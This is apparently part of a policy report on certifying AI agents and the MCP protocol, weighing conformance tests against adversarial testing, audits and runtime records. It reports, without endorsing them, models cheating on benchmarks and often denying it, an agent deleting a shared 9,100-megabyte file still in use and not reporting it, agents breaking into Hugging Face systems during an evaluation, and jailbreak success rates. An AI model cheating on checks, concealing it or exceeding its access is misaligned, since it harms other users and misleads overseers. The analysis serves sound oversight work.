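Conformance suites don't search for unknown flaws in either kind of product, but testers can attack models on a scale that no Common Criteria laboratory could afford. Gray Swan pays members of the public to do this, and reports that 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break the safeguards of 26 models. About 2.8% of the attempts worked. Only 1,179 of the participants succeeded, so roughly three-quarters of them would have reported finding nothing. A clean report from one assessor is therefore weak evidence, especially if the assessor had a few days and a fixed list of scenarios. The unofficial AIUC-1 summary quotes a figure of more than 2,000 risk scenarios for the automation company UiPath, but even with a list that long, an attacker can keep changing a method until it works.

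Assessors' incentives matter much less for open tests, because a laboratory can't win business by being lenient about a test that any customer can repeat. Openness also makes faults in the tests themselves easier to find. Sun and colleagues examined public code and found 25 omissions that MCP's suite had missed, without needing a data loss to reveal them. Infineon's library, by contrast, was secret, and its flaw went unnoticed for about five years. The advantage is smaller for commercial servers with private code, though outsiders can still send them bad messages and record the replies. It mostly disappears for certificates like AIUC-1 if customers can't rerun the tests.

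According to Patel, an evaluation laboratory knows which requirements it tested thoroughly, how far it searched for vulnerabilities and which settings the result applies to. The certificate reduces all of this to a pass-or-fail verdict. The labels "Tier 1" and "AIUC-1 certified" do the same, and they probably lose more information because conduct varies so much among models.

### Behaviour that nobody can list

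Patel argues that Common Criteria's method of testing listed claims one at a time doesn't work for a component whose behaviour comes from training. No list of its behaviours exists, its version changes whenever its weights do, and people discover its characteristic failures instead of specifying them beforehand. Patel considers it an open problem what a security requirement for such a component should state and how an evaluator would test it.

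A standard could easily set a broad requirement, such as that an agent must not delete files that other people need. But a tester can only try some situations, and the agent may behave differently in others. The test therefore measures how often the agent complies, not whether it always does, and the rate holds only for tasks like those tested. Customers will give the agent other tasks, and attackers will look for the ones where it behaves worst.

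Telling the model the rule doesn't solve the problem either, because the model may still break it, whereas a programmer can write code that enforces it every time. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) told 22 models not to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. The strictest instructions reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating.

#### How much models differ

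Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, shows how differently models can behave behind the same interface. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, or satisfying the scoring system without properly doing the job. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model attempts 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Gray Swan has tested 20 models this way.

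| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In one scenario, someone asked an agent to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. If the agent had worked through MCP, the deletion request could have been valid. The client would have sent it in the right format, the server would have checked the agent's permission and carried it out, and every conformance test would have passed.

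GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash could use the same MCP client and get the same conformance result. Yet in 1,000 tasks like Gray Swan's, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat about 8 times and Gemini 3.8 Flash about 628 times. The choice of model matters far more here than anything the suite checks. The developer's name isn't a reliable guide either, since the table's three rows for Google models differ greatly.

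These rates depend on the 25 scenarios, which may offer more chances to cheat than most jobs do, so they shouldn't be read as failure rates in ordinary offices. A difference as small as 0.8% versus 1.1% may also mean little. Other tests give different rates. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that all five models it tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most didn't admit it when asked. A certificate that quoted a rate would therefore have to name the test and the exact model.

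Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data, while MCP's suite is public. Both choices are sensible, because a developer who studies a test for malformed addresses and adds the missing check has fixed the problem, whereas a model trained on published honesty tests may learn only to pass them.

### What interface certificates are good for

Interface conformance is still useful, most immediately because it helps products from different companies work together. If each of 10 AI applications needed its own connector to each of 50 tools, developers would have to build 500 connectors. With a common protocol, they would need 60 implementations, one for each application and tool, but these must all follow the same rules to work together. NIST gives the risk of a fragmented market as one reason for its initiative.

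Conformance tests can also check authentication, where an error can be serious even if the model behaves well. A test can present an expired token, or one from the wrong authorization server, and check whether the software rejects it. A suite run on every release should catch flaws like the Python SDK's mishandling of tokens.

These checks matter more the worse the model behaves. Suppose a user lets an agent read a calendar but not contacts. The model may request the contacts anyway, because of a prompt injection or a shortcut it has found. If the server enforces the permission correctly, it will refuse the request whatever caused it. Ordinary software that has to follow its rules exactly provides much of people's protection from an unreliable model, and conformance testing is well suited to checking whether it follows them.

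Agreed message formats also make records easier to check. A company that uses tools from 20 vendors can log every call in the same form, which helps investigators work out what an agent did. Patel notes that when a device rejects a wrong password over an encrypted connection, a laboratory evaluator sees the connection close but can't see why. A protocol could require software to log the reason for each refusal, and a test suite with access to the log could check that too.

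Finally, tests get known mistakes fixed. Even the careless scanning companies in Rahaman and colleagues' experiment got some flaws removed from the shop. An automatic suite should do at least as well with the errors it covers, and running it on every release costs almost nothing.

People may read "conformant" as "safe". Buyers made this mistake with the USB drives and with Windows 2000, even though they could have found the correct information in public documents. Desai expects AI customers to make it too, mistaking a favourable report with a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system. The certificate would do harm if it led a company to give an agent more access or drop other precautions. There is no good data yet on whether companies do this with AI certificates.

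### Which remedies would help

#### Certificates that state their scope

A certificate for an AI product could list the protocol version, the test suite version, the model, the permitted tools and the requirements that no test covers. MCP's new rule linking requirements to tests would supply part of this information.

The older regimes give little reason to think that disclosure alone will work. Common Criteria schemes already publish Security Targets, and most buyers don't read them. Patel suggests publishing the evaluated configuration in a form that software can check, but doubts whether purchasing departments would use the extra information. The host application may be better placed to use it. It could compare a server's current version and tools with its certificate and warn the user about any difference. This check would be easy to build and wouldn't require anyone to open a document.

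#### Expiry when the version changes

Automatic expiry suits protocol software because the developer can rerun the test suite the same day. It caused problems under FIPS 140 only because retesting took so long.

An assessor could repeat automated tests of a model's behaviour at every change and save the expensive human testing for major changes. For software that changes continuously, Patel mentions two alternatives: certifying the process that produces each version and testing a sample of the results, or certifying a small, stable core and leaving the rest uncertified. Patel thinks either would make a certificate mean less than it does now. A stable core looks more promising for AI products, since the code that checks permissions can stay the same while the model changes. The certificate would then cover what the agent may access, but not how it behaves.

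#### Assessors that the vendor doesn't choose

This remedy has the strongest evidence, thanks to the Gujarat trial. The Federation of American Scientists proposes something similar for AI, a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from the industry and assign an auditor to each audit.

The trial suggests that the clearinghouse should also make surprise checks of the auditors' work. Under the proposal, the fee would be optional, so the developers with the most to hide could stay out, at least until customers or the law made it hard to refuse. Even an honest auditor can report only on what the standard covers. The clearinghouse would add little to interface tests that anyone can rerun, but it would be much more useful for judgements about agents, where one assessor can be more thorough than another.

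#### Separate adversarial testing

Patel advises vendors whose products face serious attackers to buy deeper attack testing separately, instead of expecting it from the certificate. This makes sense for agents. The tester should be free to attack anything, including the model, and should report the number of attempts as well as successes. A buyer can learn more from comparing success rates like those in Gray Swan's November 2026 competition than from 24 passes. The rates there ranged from 0.3% per attempt for the most resistant model to 11.4% for the least.

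Nobody has shown by experiment that such testing reduces later losses. Its results can also go out of date, because attackers share methods and a model that resisted attacks in November may not resist them in March. The results should be dated and kept separate from the conformance verdict, so that a good result on one can't hide a bad result on the other.

#### Revocation after incidents

A certificate can't be worth much if no failure leads to its revocation, and the TRUSTe seal came close to that. But revocation can leave customers with no certified version to use, as it did with the YubiKey. Suspending a certificate for new sales while existing customers install a fix would avoid some of that harm.

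A certifier can't act on incidents it doesn't hear about. In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, a set of ten voluntary practices for companies that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The practices include notifying the government and sharing information publicly. However, the document defines a control incident as covering only actions that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take. This excludes data leaks caused by prompt injection, so a certification scheme would need to require reporting of a broader range of incidents.

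The scheme would also have to decide who was responsible, since the agent's vendor, the model's developer and the customer who set the permissions might each have contributed. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists information sharing and the division of these responsibilities as future work. Until that is settled, a scheme could at least base each decision on a specific unmet requirement and publish its reasons. Otherwise it might repeat the card industry's habit of treating a breach as proof that the firm hadn't complied.

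#### Evidence from the running system

All the remedies so far depend on somebody examining the product at intervals, whereas TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is an open standard for recording what an agent does while it runs. The security company OPAQUE developed it with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and a research institute (Poireault, 2026, *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*). The Linux Foundation took over its governance in August 2026.

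TRACE uses security features built into the processor to produce a record that outsiders can verify. The record links the computing environment, the software that ran, the policies in force, the sensitivity of the data and the tools the agent used. One party produces the record, another verifies it, and a third, such as a customer, decides whether to rely on it. A public log can make later alterations detectable.

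Such records would cover the time between assessments, which a PCI DSS assessor never sees directly. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. OPAQUE argues from this incident that written policies and settings don't prove which controls stayed in force. OPAQUE sells technology in this field, but its argument is sound. With runtime records, a customer could check whether the certified version was running and so detect an unannounced change of software, and perhaps of model.

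The records depend on keys inside the hardware, and researchers have extracted keys from certified chips more than once. They also would have only partly helped against the mistakes Jon Green described, because a record that a certified library was loaded doesn't prove that the product called it. TRACE's reference library had nearly 135,000 downloads in its first ten weeks, but there is no evidence yet of how many customers check the records or what problems they have found.

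A TRACE record could show which tool the agent used to delete the other team's file and which policy allowed it, but the record wouldn't have prevented the deletion. A policy requiring a person to approve deletions in shared storage might have, and a conformance test could check that the software enforces such a policy.
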